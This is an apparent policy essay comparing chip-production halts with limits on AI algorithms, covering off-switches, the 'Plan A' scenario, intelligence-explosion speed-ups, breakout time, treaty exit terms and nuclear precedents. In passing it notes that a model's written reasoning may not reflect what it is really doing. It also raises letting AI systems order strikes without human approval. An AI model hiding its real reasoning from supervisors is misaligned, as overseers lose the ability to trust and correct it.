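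This is still a design proposal. A new chip takes nearly two years to design and bring into production, and the roughly 20 million AI chips already in use don't contain these circuits. In the earlier example of a stock of 100 chips and production of 50 a year, chips with off-switches would make up 50 of the 130 in service after one year of production and 122 of 173 after three. Petrie has also proposed a version that relies on firmware and the security hardware in existing chips. It would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat by physically attacking a single part.

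Even if the hardware worked perfectly, the speed of a restart would depend on who had to sign the licences. If the United States and China both had to sign each one, either could stop the other from resuming, even after the reason for the pause had gone. If one signature were enough, either government could end the pause for the chips under its control in a day.

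## Growth through chips or through software: which is easier to reverse

Off-switches, production bans and building moratoriums all act on hardware and leave researchers free to improve algorithms. A government that wants to slow AI could instead restrict software and let chips accumulate. One of these approaches may be much harder to reverse than the other.

### What keeps growing during a chip halt

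In symbols, effective compute is

E = C × A

C is the computing power of the installed chips. A is how much a unit of that power achieves, compared with some starting date. In an example from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded research on AI risk, one operation with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, so A would have risen from 1 to 10 in five years.

A halt in chip production directly affects only C. The table applies two rates of algorithmic progress to the earlier example, in which the world starts with 100 chips and each year loses a fifth of its stock and can make 50 new ones.

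| Situation after two years | Chips | Effective compute if algorithms improve 3x a year | Effective compute if they improve 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock held at 100 | 100 | 900 | 3,600 |
| No new chips | 64 | 576 | 2,304 |
| Full output | 154 | 1,386 | 5,544 |

If the chip stock stays at 100, better algorithms multiply effective compute over two years by 9 at the lower rate of progress and by 36 at the higher rate. If production stops completely and a third of the chips drop out, effective compute still rises almost sixfold at the lower rate and 23-fold at the higher one.

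The halt does delay growth in effective compute, but the delay is shorter when algorithms improve faster. With the fabs at full output and algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute would have reached 576 after about 16 months, so the two-year halt has delayed it by about eight months. At sixfold a year, the delay is only about five months.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

A common estimate is that the computation language models needed for a given result halved about every eight months up to 2023, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. The plausible range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 have not settled the rate, and some are around sixfold per year or higher.

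A is hard to estimate partly because researchers cannot observe it directly. They infer it from models that differ in size, design and training data, and their estimates depend on which capability they hold fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because the term also covers better data. A ban on publishing new algorithms would therefore still allow some software progress through better data.

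These rates also come from years in which computing power was growing quickly. Algorithm research uses a lot of computing power because researchers have to test their ideas, and some ideas help only in large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Using the Transformer was equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute in training runs of about 10^15 arithmetic operations, and to a 28-fold increase at about 10^17.

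On those figures, each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubled the Transformer's advantage. Much of the extra gain over those years came from running the same algorithm on more chips, though someone measuring progress could easily have credited it to a series of new algorithms. In the experiments, this one design change accounted for most of the efficiency gain that could be explained. If later progress has worked the same way, part of it would stop when the chip supply stopped growing.

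That would make a chip halt considerably more effective. If the halt in the example slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year, effective compute would be 256 after two years, and the delay would be about 16 months instead of eight.

A crux in the debate over how fast AI could improve through software alone, according to Josephson in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether the most important algorithms work as well in small models as in large ones. If they do, researchers can find them with few chips, but if their benefits appear only in large models, a chip shortage slows their discovery. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) draws the same distinction for export controls, which could slow AI substantially if the algorithms need large models and much less if they don't.

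*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the view that compute matters a great deal to AI progress. It compares OpenAI's research compute with the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate, but that doesn't show that one caused the other, and the compute figures rely partly on guesses about which chips OpenAI used and at what price. The forecast also assumes that software alone cannot produce runaway growth.

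Once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, they could find better algorithms, which would produce better systems that could improve the algorithms further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that progress could plausibly accelerate in this way even if the amount of hardware never changed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. That would take 27 years at a steady threefold increase per year, but in an explosion the yearly rate would rise. Halting chip production might do little to stop an explosion that had already begun.

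### AI 2040: Plan A

Fear of a software explosion motivates the most detailed proposal for restricting software instead of chips, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. It is a long scenario with technical supplements, and the group presents it as a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

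The two countries first locate the world's large concentrations of AI chips and agree to audits of data centres. From about 2030 a joint body, the Consortium, restricts software progress. Companies may look for new algorithms but must publish what they find, and the Consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Most of the improvement in AI then comes from larger training runs on monitored chips.

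Under the plan, the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040, according to a supplement that Forethought quotes. Rodriguez and Cox, writing about an interview with Kokotajlo, report that countries would limit growth to one doubling a year by trading compute permits. AI development would pause in the mid-2030s at systems that outperform top human experts, and the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had worked out how to make more capable systems safe.

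One reason to prefer growth through chips is that it may let developers build capable systems that are easier to supervise. Developers with plenty of compute can use very large models that write out their reasoning in readable text, while those with little compute have more of an incentive to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers with no obvious meaning to a human. Forethought agrees that this is a big advantage, although written reasoning helps a supervisor only if it reflects what the model is really doing.

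Another reason is that a project hidden from inspectors can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. *Additional research for Plan A* includes a reply in which one of the plan's authors says they scale compute deliberately for this reason. A reader there quotes the project's estimate that, with competent American enforcement, China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute if it began diverting chips a year before the deal.

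Suppose a covert project has 1 per cent of the compute that the frontier developers had when the deal began. If algorithms improve threefold a year and every improvement leaks, the project matches the original frontier in a little over four years. At sixfold a year it takes about two and a half years, and if regulators hold the gain to 1.5-fold a year, it takes more than 11. Growth in the legal data centres does not help the covert project, but leaked algorithms do, so restricting algorithms keeps it far behind.

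The scenario includes a Chinese covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. One reader was baffled that the project would need until about 2044 to finish what the scenario treats as one year's work for the leading companies. The authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little of it. Their answer relies heavily on the assumption that algorithm research needs many chips.

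The plan's growth also has a political purpose. An agreement that brings new data centres and rising incomes gives people a reason to keep it. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the plan rejects a full shutdown as unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

But much more compute would be dangerous if the agreement collapsed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* therefore lists reversibility among the plan's principles. Under the plan, the parties would destroy the compute added after the deal if the deal broke down, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction.

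### Dry tinder

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan could make a later intelligence explosion much faster. It compares the new data centres to dry tinder piled beside a fire that people have only temporarily contained.

Fivefold annual growth from the start of 2030 to the start of 2033 multiplies compute by about 125, which Forethought rounds to 100. Compute grows fivefold again the following year, then about 16-fold over six years at the middle of the later range of growth rates. That is roughly another hundredfold by 2040, or 10,000-fold in all.

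The next step is an estimate that Forethought attributes to the AI Futures Project, that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown K-fold, the speed-up is

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ K)

For K = 100 this gives 5², or 25. For K = 10,000 it gives 5⁴, or 625, which Forethought rounds to about 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks after a breakdown in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

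Almost everything in this calculation is an assumption. The growth in compute comes from a scenario, and the one-year explosion is only a reference point. The factor of five matters most because the formula applies it four times. The table shows how the result changes if that factor is lower.

| Speed-up for each tenfold rise in compute | Speed-up by 2033 | Speed-up by 2040 | Length of a one-year explosion in 2040 |
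|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4x | 16x | 23 days |
| 3x | 9x | 81x | 4.5 days |
| 5x | 25x | 625x | 14 hours |

Growth between 2034 and 2040 is also uncertain. If it were a factor of five, the speed-up by 2040 would be about 240 at the bottom of the scenario's range and about 1,600 at the top.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some work, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result, takes the same time however many chips there are. If such work makes up 5 per cent of the one-year explosion, or 18 days, and compute speeds up the rest by a factor of 625, the whole process still takes about 19 days. The objection makes the one-day figure hard to believe, but 19 days would still leave governments very little time to respond.

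If a country broke the agreement, software could add to the rapid growth that new chips would allow. The algorithms the Consortium had banned would be public, so the country could start using them at once. By the late 2030s, many more companies and countries would also have enough compute to try using them.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Forethought says that if an explosion was already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, the plan could create the danger it was meant to avoid. Another reader of the LessWrong post doubts that current language models are close to an explosion but still thinks the data centres make AI more dangerous, because a human researcher who found a better method could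 run it in all of them.

### Would China destroy its own data centres?

The scenario relies on the threat of mutual destruction to prevent this. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and American chips would stop unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement. If one country cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and bomb the cheating country's data centres.

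Forethought doubts that a victim would detect cheating and act on it fast enough. The cheater could copy its model weights and algorithms elsewhere before it was bombed, and might already have disabled the off-switches. Even an intact switch would have to work quickly. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would be reasonable if an intelligence explosion took two weeks but useless if it took 14 hours.

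Forethought's biggest doubt is whether a government would enforce the agreement under Plan A. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. The same fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching a nuclear attack would discourage China from enforcing the agreement.

Destruction would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of active compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Both countries would keep some chips in cold storage, in proportion to what they owned before the deal, when the United States had 80 per cent and China 8 per cent. If only the stored chips survived, China's compute would fall from a little over half of America's to a tenth.

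A country with working chip factories could soon replace destroyed data centres, and one with advanced robots could rebuild the factories. The scenario therefore puts chip factories and robots in special zones that the rival can also destroy. By 2040 these zones would contain most of the physical economy.

One possible fix that Forethought raises is to let highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval. This would prevent a government from hesitating, but also from stopping a response to a false alarm. In this respect, Plan A's way of making compute reversible depends on making enforcement mistakes very hard to undo.

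### Freezing chips first

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments ban compute growth and fab construction and let software improve slowly. Because it expects to learn more about which approach is safer, it argues that governments should start with the one they can more easily abandon. If software turns out to be more dangerous, they can allow more chips. If they start with chips and find that mutual destruction doesn't work, they have to persuade owners to destroy enormously valuable data centres and fabs.

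A government could in principle wait for chips to wear out instead of destroying them, but reversing a large buildup this way would take decades. If a fifth of the remaining stock goes out of service each year and isn't replaced, a hundredfold increase takes about 21 years to disappear, and a 10,000-fold increase takes about 41. Governments could suspend the chips much sooner with off-switches, but whoever ended the suspension could use them again.

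How easily a chip freeze can be reversed depends on how governments carry it out. A fab that made only enough chips to replace worn-out ones (40 per cent of its full rate in the earlier example) would keep its engineers in practice and could return to full output fairly quickly. If governments halted production altogether for several years, they would also have to rebuild the skills and suppliers lost during the halt.

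Even after a well-managed freeze, governments could not quickly make up the missed growth in compute. New fabs take years to build, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute scale adds about a year to lead times. Forethought concedes that bringing more compute online will take a while. If governments found in 2033 that they needed much larger models to keep their AI systems supervisable, they might have to stop improving software for several years until the chips arrived.

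Software progress is irreversible in its own way because nobody can withdraw an algorithm once others have learned it. Governments can only influence later progress. Suppose chip production stays frozen for five years while algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Each chip can then do the work of 243 chips at the start of the freeze. Covert projects get the same gain if the algorithms have leaked, and so does every new chip made after governments lift the freeze.

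To limit the leaks, Forethought proposes that companies improve their security, favour algorithms that work well only with a great deal of compute, and design software so closely around their own chips that it runs badly on others. The Transformer experiments suggest the second measure might work, since a larger project gained 28-fold and one with a hundredth of its compute gained only sixfold. But the smaller project still gained, and these measures would have to keep working for years against governments with good spies.

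The table compares several paths from 2030 to 2040, with effective compute in 2030 set to 1. "Half speed" means that a normal year of algorithmic progress takes two years.

| Path | Growth in chips | Growth in algorithms | Effective compute in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A with no software progress | 10,000x | None | 10,000 |
| Plan A with software at half speed | 10,000x | 243x | 2.4 million |
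| Frozen chips with software at 3x a year | None | 59,000x | 59,000 |
| Frozen chips with software at half speed | None | 243x | 243 |

A chip freeze would hold effective compute below the first path only if algorithms improved by less than about 2.5-fold a year. They might well improve that slowly if research depends on growing compute. Plan A also needs its restrictions on software to work. If they only halved the pace of algorithmic progress, effective compute under Plan A would be about 40 times as high as under a chip freeze with no limits on software. Plan A predicts some algorithmic progress, so the first path is an ideal case.

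It is doubtful that regulators could control software that tightly. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's release post thinks they could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, because an understaffed agency would have to judge vague papers from many countries and persuade busy presidents to act on small warning signs. The commenter trusts governments much more to control chips, fabs and EUV machines, which are physical objects. Another commenter, a podcast host, says the plan's co-author Romeo Dean has accepted that most of the slowdown must come from regulation, since publishing every discovery would not be enough.

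Software growth under a chip freeze would be hard to govern too. A reader of Forethought's post worries that someone could discover a kind of AI that learns from far less data, which would make the pace of progress unpredictable. According to a reply to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, sudden breakthroughs that need much less compute than frontier AI have been rare. That is somewhat reassuring for a pause of a few years, but over decades a single breakthrough could make old limits on chips useless.

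*Additional research for Plan A* calls for a full scenario that limits capabilities mainly through compute, and says this might be easier to enforce than Plan A. One of Plan A's authors, when asked about going further and dismantling the chip supply chain, said that might be as good as Plan A or better.

The same author warned that a covert project with 100,000 chips might give its owner an advantage in a world that had given up its legal data centres, though it would give little in a world full of them. In the author's example, such a project improves its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 over ten years (about 26 to 58 per cent a year) and comes within a few years of automating AI research while governments are still negotiating how to restart. Governments that had kept their fabs in working order could respond by making chips again, but the first ones would take months to arrive.

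## When a slow restart is the purpose

A government that worries its halt to chip production was a mistake wants its own fabs to restart quickly, but if it distrusts a rival, it wants the rival's fabs to restart slowly. An agreement between them would probably apply the same rules to both, so each would have to accept a slow restart of its own fabs to ensure a slow restart of the other's.

A quick restart makes such an agreement easier to leave, because a country that walked out would have new AI chips within months. It also gives the other countries less time to notice, agree on what the evidence means and respond. Arms-control experts use the term "breakout time" for how long a party that abandons an agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability.

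### Adding up breakout time

For a country that has to make new chips before it can train a forbidden model,

breakout time = restart time + time to make the missing chips + training time

If the country needs N chips, already holds S and can make P a month, the middle term is (N − S)/P. A country that already holds all the chips it needs can start training without waiting for its factories.

Suppose a country wants to train a forbidden model as large as GPT-6 Astra, which takes 100,000 chips about five months, in line with Fithian's estimate. The country has data centres ready and 20,000 hidden chips, as many as could be missing worldwide if governments found 99.9 per cent of all chips. Its fabs can make 20,000 chips a month once they are running, so the other 80,000 take four months. A warm fab needs four months to restart, a cold one 12, and a dismantled one 42, which is roughly how long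 Intel took to equip Fab 42.

The country could start training on the hidden chips and add new ones as they arrive, because developers can reload a checkpoint onto a larger cluster. The simple sum is based on waiting for all 100,000 chips instead. The whole run takes 500,000 chip-months.

| State of the fabs | Restart | Breakout time if training waits for all the chips | Breakout time if training starts at once |
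|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| Cold | 12 months | 21 months | 16 months |
| Dismantled | 42 months | 51 months | 25 months |

In the bottom right corner, the country completes its breakout using only its hidden chips, long before the factory reopens. If it had no hidden chips, its breakout time would be 11 months with warm fabs and 49 months with dismantled ones. Dismantling therefore helps an agreement far more once inspectors have found the existing chips.

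Better algorithms shorten all these times. If algorithms became three times as efficient before the breakout began, the 20,000 hidden chips could train the model in a little over eight months, even if every fab had been dismantled.

### The honest side has to restart too

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models how long a country has to respond when its rival cheats. This window is the time the rival needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. In Gan's main example, the rival starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. It learns much of what it knows from the leader, so it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

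If both countries pause but keep adding chips, the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A shorter catch-up time requires more spending on monitoring to deter cheating. In the example, the agreement stops being worth its cost to both countries after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, this would happen after 10.9 months.

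With no growth in compute, the rival in the model would need somewhat more than 12 months to catch up, and that time would not shrink as the pause went on. This is an argument for stopping chip production. However, a slow restart also hurts the country that kept its word. The agreement lasts 18.9 months if the leader can resume without delay, 14.8 months if it needs one month to resume, and 10.9 months if it needs two. If the delay is more than about five months, the agreement's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits even on the first day.

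A country that could respond only by restarting its fabs would be close to that limit with a warm plant and far beyond it with a cold one. It would need another response, such as sanctions, military force or chips in monitored storage. The stored chips would also help it cheat. Gan's costs and payoffs are illustrative, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the dates.

### MIRI's rules for chips and for the machines that make them

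MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let monitored fabs keep making AI chips. Monitors would track each chip from fabrication, through testing and packaging, to installation in a declared data centre.

The rules for selling chipmaking machines are much stricter than those for selling AI chips. A member can normally expect approval to sell AI chips to another member. To sell the machines, it needs a consensus of the Executive Council. The council starts with the United States and China as its only members, so either could veto the sale. The council has to consider whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty.

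The drafters' reason is that chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for many. They worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the chips in service drop out each year, a single shipment of 50 chips shrinks to 16 after five years, while a new factory that makes 50 a year has 168 in service.

The council may also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that members can replace old chips and expand a little but cannot stockpile them. The cap limits S in the breakout formula but does little to slow a restart, because a fab that makes fewer chips keeps all its machines. The controls on equipment sales do more to limit capacity, as does a separate article that restricts research on better AI chips and how to make them.

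A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that time, it has to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, with monitors watching. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to match the members' limit and is starting to build a data centre. To stay ahead, the members need to be free to exceed the limit before the data centre is finished, and the fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build.

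The limits on what a country may do during the notice period matter as much as the period's length. In the worked example, a country could spend Finke's four months of notice restarting a warm fab without training anything. On the day it left, the fab would be running and the country would be only about six months from a finished model, whereas under MIRI's rules it would have lost the fab by then.

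Such harsh exit terms could discourage countries from joining. Finke argues that governments will want a plausible way out because their views on AI may change quickly, and that they are more likely to break an agreement without one. MIRI's drafters acknowledge that their exit terms go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties.

### Krueger's plan and a target of two to three years

MIRI's drafters also considered removing the chips and the supply chain altogether, which might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it because they think monitoring can work and that the extra time is not clearly worth the loss of every AI chip.

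David Krueger reached the opposite conclusion in April 2026, when he called for governments to "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain". Governments would buy out the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand in unaccounted-for chips. Krueger thinks that if the world is full of AI chips, people will eventually have to choose between catastrophic misuse and mass surveillance, and that removing the hardware avoids the choice. Governments might still have to watch former chip engineers in case they secretly restarted production, but this would affect far fewer people than mass surveillance.

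Krueger expects dismantling to work less well the longer governments wait, because chips and the knowledge to make them keep spreading. Six months later he co-wrote the hardwired pause proposal, which would keep the fabs running.

A September 2026 proposal starts with breakout time, a concept borrowed from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and sets a minimum of two to three years. This minimum allows for the estimate being wrong by a factor of three and is meant to give confidence that the real figure is at least one year, so that slow-moving governments have time to act.

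Freezing AI at its current level would not meet that target. The author thinks AI systems that can improve themselves without human help are one to two years away at the present pace. Governments would therefore have to destroy the weights of the most capable models, including GPT-6, or allow far fewer chips. They could trade one restriction against the other, since a weaker permitted model with a limit of 2N chips per owner might give the same breakout time as a stronger one with a limit of N. They could not lower the starting capability very far, because anyone can already download models only six to eight months behind the best.

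In the worked example, breakout takes more than two years only if the fabs are dismantled, and even then only slightly more. A two-year target would therefore require governments to find nearly all the hidden chips and keep algorithms from improving.

### Iran's centrifuges

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate the form that bombs need. Before the July 2015 nuclear agreement, American officials estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. They wanted to lengthen this to at least a year and keep it there for ten years.

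Iran reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, and only 5,060 of those could enrich uranium. It was allowed to store the rest rather than destroy them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) kept them under seal and surveillance at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10 tonnes to 300 kilograms. The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had taken the required steps.

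President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. By January 2021 the breakout time was three or four months, according to Antony Blinken, who was about to become secretary of state. In February 2023 the Pentagon official Colin Kahl told Congress that it had fallen to about 12 days.

This fall came mostly from Iran's newer centrifuges, which enriched uranium much faster, and from its accumulation of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The stored centrifuges explain little of it. The estimate of one year was reasonable while all the limits held, but it depended on the uranium stock and the technology as well as on the sealed centrifuges. A country with hidden chips or much better algorithms could get around a seal on a chip factory just as easily.

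Iran did destroy one important component, the core vessel of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium. It removed the vessel and filled it with concrete. In 2019 the head of its nuclear programme, Ali Akbar Salehi, said Iran had secretly bought spare tubes of the same kind as those filled in the vessel. Dismantling a fab would likewise give less protection if the owner had hidden spare parts, though buying a spare EUV machine secretly is much harder.

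### North Korea's reactor

In 1994, North Korea froze the small reactor at Yongbyon where it made plutonium, under a deal with the United States, but left it intact. The deal collapsed in late 2002, and North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors that December. It had the reactor running again by the end of February 2003, so reversing the eight-year halt took about two months.

The next deal was supposed to be harder to undo. North Korea shut the reactor down in July 2007, and in November it began to disable the reactor, the plant that makes its fuel and the plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. American specialists supervised the work, and US officials wanted it to take about a year to reverse. In June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

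In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors again. Later that month it announced that it had begun extracting plutonium, and in November it said it had finished processing 8,000 used fuel rods by the end of August. The reactor stayed off for much longer. North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, and satellite images showed steam in late August that year. Instead of replacing the cooling tower, it cooled the reactor with river water.

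One plant came back in weeks and the other after more than four years, although the disabling was meant to delay them by about a year. The reactor may have stayed shut so long because North Korea was in no hurry to use it, rather than because it was hard to repair. North Korea was also developing uranium enrichment, and in November 2010 it showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. After announcing the reactor's restart, it needed about five months to complete it, though some of the work could have begun earlier.

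The cooling tower also shows that visibly destroying a plant may achieve little. An inspector at a chip factory should worry less about the building than about the parts that are hardest to replace, such as the mirrors in the EUV machines. A chip factory would probably be harder to restore than Yongbyon or Natanz, because North Korea and Iran could make much of their own equipment, and no country can currently do that for leading-edge chips.

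### What if the halt is a mistake?

A slower restart delays a country that cheats, but it also delays everyone else if the danger proves to be small. In the worked example, dismantling a fab instead of keeping it warm adds 15 months to the breakout time of a country with 20,000 hidden chips, which gives members of the agreement that much more warning. It also adds 38 months to the restart, and members would give up production for that time.

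Whether dismantling is worth the extra delay depends on how much harm a breakout would do. Suppose there is an even chance that the halt was a mistake, in which case the extra delay would do 100 units of harm. If a successful breakout would do 1,000 units of harm, dismantling is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of one by more than five percentage points. If a breakout would do 100,000 units of harm, the reduction only has to exceed 0.05 percentage points. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will therefore favour dismantling even if it improves enforcement only slightly.

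But enforcement can also do lasting harm. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by a former adviser to the US government on chip export controls, warns that whoever controlled the world's compute could use it to establish a permanent dictatorship. Governments can control uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity, but AI chips have many legitimate uses. The adviser spent months looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous uses while protecting users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

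MIRI's drafters concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, but they expect superintelligence to concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. Krueger's plan would leave less computing to monitor, but it would make any surviving chips and fabs extremely valuable to whoever held them.

### Phones and laptops

Dismantling the most advanced fabs would also affect ordinary electronics. About 40 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 goes to products other than AI chips, according to the figures given earlier. Krueger plays this down, arguing that phones and laptops have improved little in recent years and that consumers could accept older chips. But older fabs would have to make enough of those chips while still supplying their existing customers.

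Governments could let the advanced fabs keep making phone and laptop processors. But, as in any product halt, the fabs would stay almost as ready to make AI chips as a warm plant, which is a drawback when the restart is meant to be slow.

A compromise would be to close the plants that AI chips depend on and phones mostly don't, especially those for high-bandwidth memory and the largest kind of advanced packaging. Consumers would lose little, and a country that broke the pause would have to rebuild those plants or settle for slower chips. It might choose slower chips, since a chip with ordinary memory can still train a model, though less efficiently.

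### Countries that stay outside

A halt changes the balance between members and outsiders even if every member obeys it. Suppose the members have 80 AI chips and a country outside the agreement has 10. The members stop production, while the outsider continues to make five a year. Each side loses a fifth of its stock every year.

| Year | Members | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 5 | 26 | 20 |
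| 8 | 13 | 22 |

The members' lead falls from 8:1 to less than 1.5:1 in five years. If they then decide to resume but have dismantled their fabs, they are still waiting for new chips in year eight. By then the outsider has overtaken them without expanding its factories. The members can eventually rebuild their stock, but the outsider will keep the eight years of manufacturing experience it has gained.

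China is the most likely country to build a separate supply chain, and it already makes some notable AI chips. If it stayed out of the halt, it would have a strong reason to build that supply chain faster. If it joined, MIRI's rule on equipment sales would let the United States block the machines China lacks, whereas dismantling everyone's factories would remove an advantage that the United States and its allies took decades to build. Each country therefore has a reason to prefer the version of the halt that the other is likely to reject.

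Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a hidden fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If less demanding chips became sufficient, hidden fabs would become more realistic, though they would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied. If a government built its fabs openly, other countries would have to rely on trade restrictions or threats to stop it.

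*The Closing Window* notes that chip production would become much harder to track if the supply chain spread to more countries, and rates that loss as difficult to reverse. An agreement that allows monitored production gives other countries less reason to build their own supply chains, because they can join and keep buying chips.

### Warm under guard, or dismantled in stages

Some of these objections are weaker if a fab can restart quickly with everybody's consent and only slowly without it. Inspectors could live at a warm fab while it ran test wafers, so the other members would know within days if it started making AI chips. This would speed up detection but would not slow the restart, so in the worked example the other members would still have only about ten months to respond.

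Members could gain time by storing an essential component in another country. If that country held the mirrors from a fab's EUV machines, a restart that all members had approved would only require returning the mirrors, reassembly and requalification. A country that broke out of the agreement would have to make its own mirrors, which Zeiss took more than 25 years to learn to do. Nobody appears to have tried this with a whole fab. Removing and refitting the delicate mirrors might damage them, so it would be sensible to test the procedure on a few machines first.

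The country that held the mirrors could also veto the restart, and it might refuse to return them after the danger had passed. MIRI's draft treaty mentions similar safeguards for AI chips, including locks that need approval from several countries and data centres built abroad, where others could seize or destroy them. Plan A's threat of mutual destruction is a more violent version of these safeguards.

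Dismantling in stages would let governments postpone the hardest decision. They could keep all the fabs warm for the first two years, then remove the memory and packaging lines if the evidence of danger had grown, and destroy the lithography machines only if that evidence had become very strong. Each stage would lengthen the breakout time and make the halt harder to undo, when governments had more reason to want both.

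Rivals would have to dismantle their chip factories in step, because if one side finished first, the other could keep its factories and pull ahead. If they removed a tenth of their original capacity in each of ten matching rounds, neither would ever be more than a tenth ahead, and inspectors could check each round before the next began. Inspectors have done similar work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, verifying the destruction of most of the 97 production facilities its members declared. But those facilities had few defenders by then, whereas the owners and customers of chip fabs would lobby hard to stop the process after the first round.
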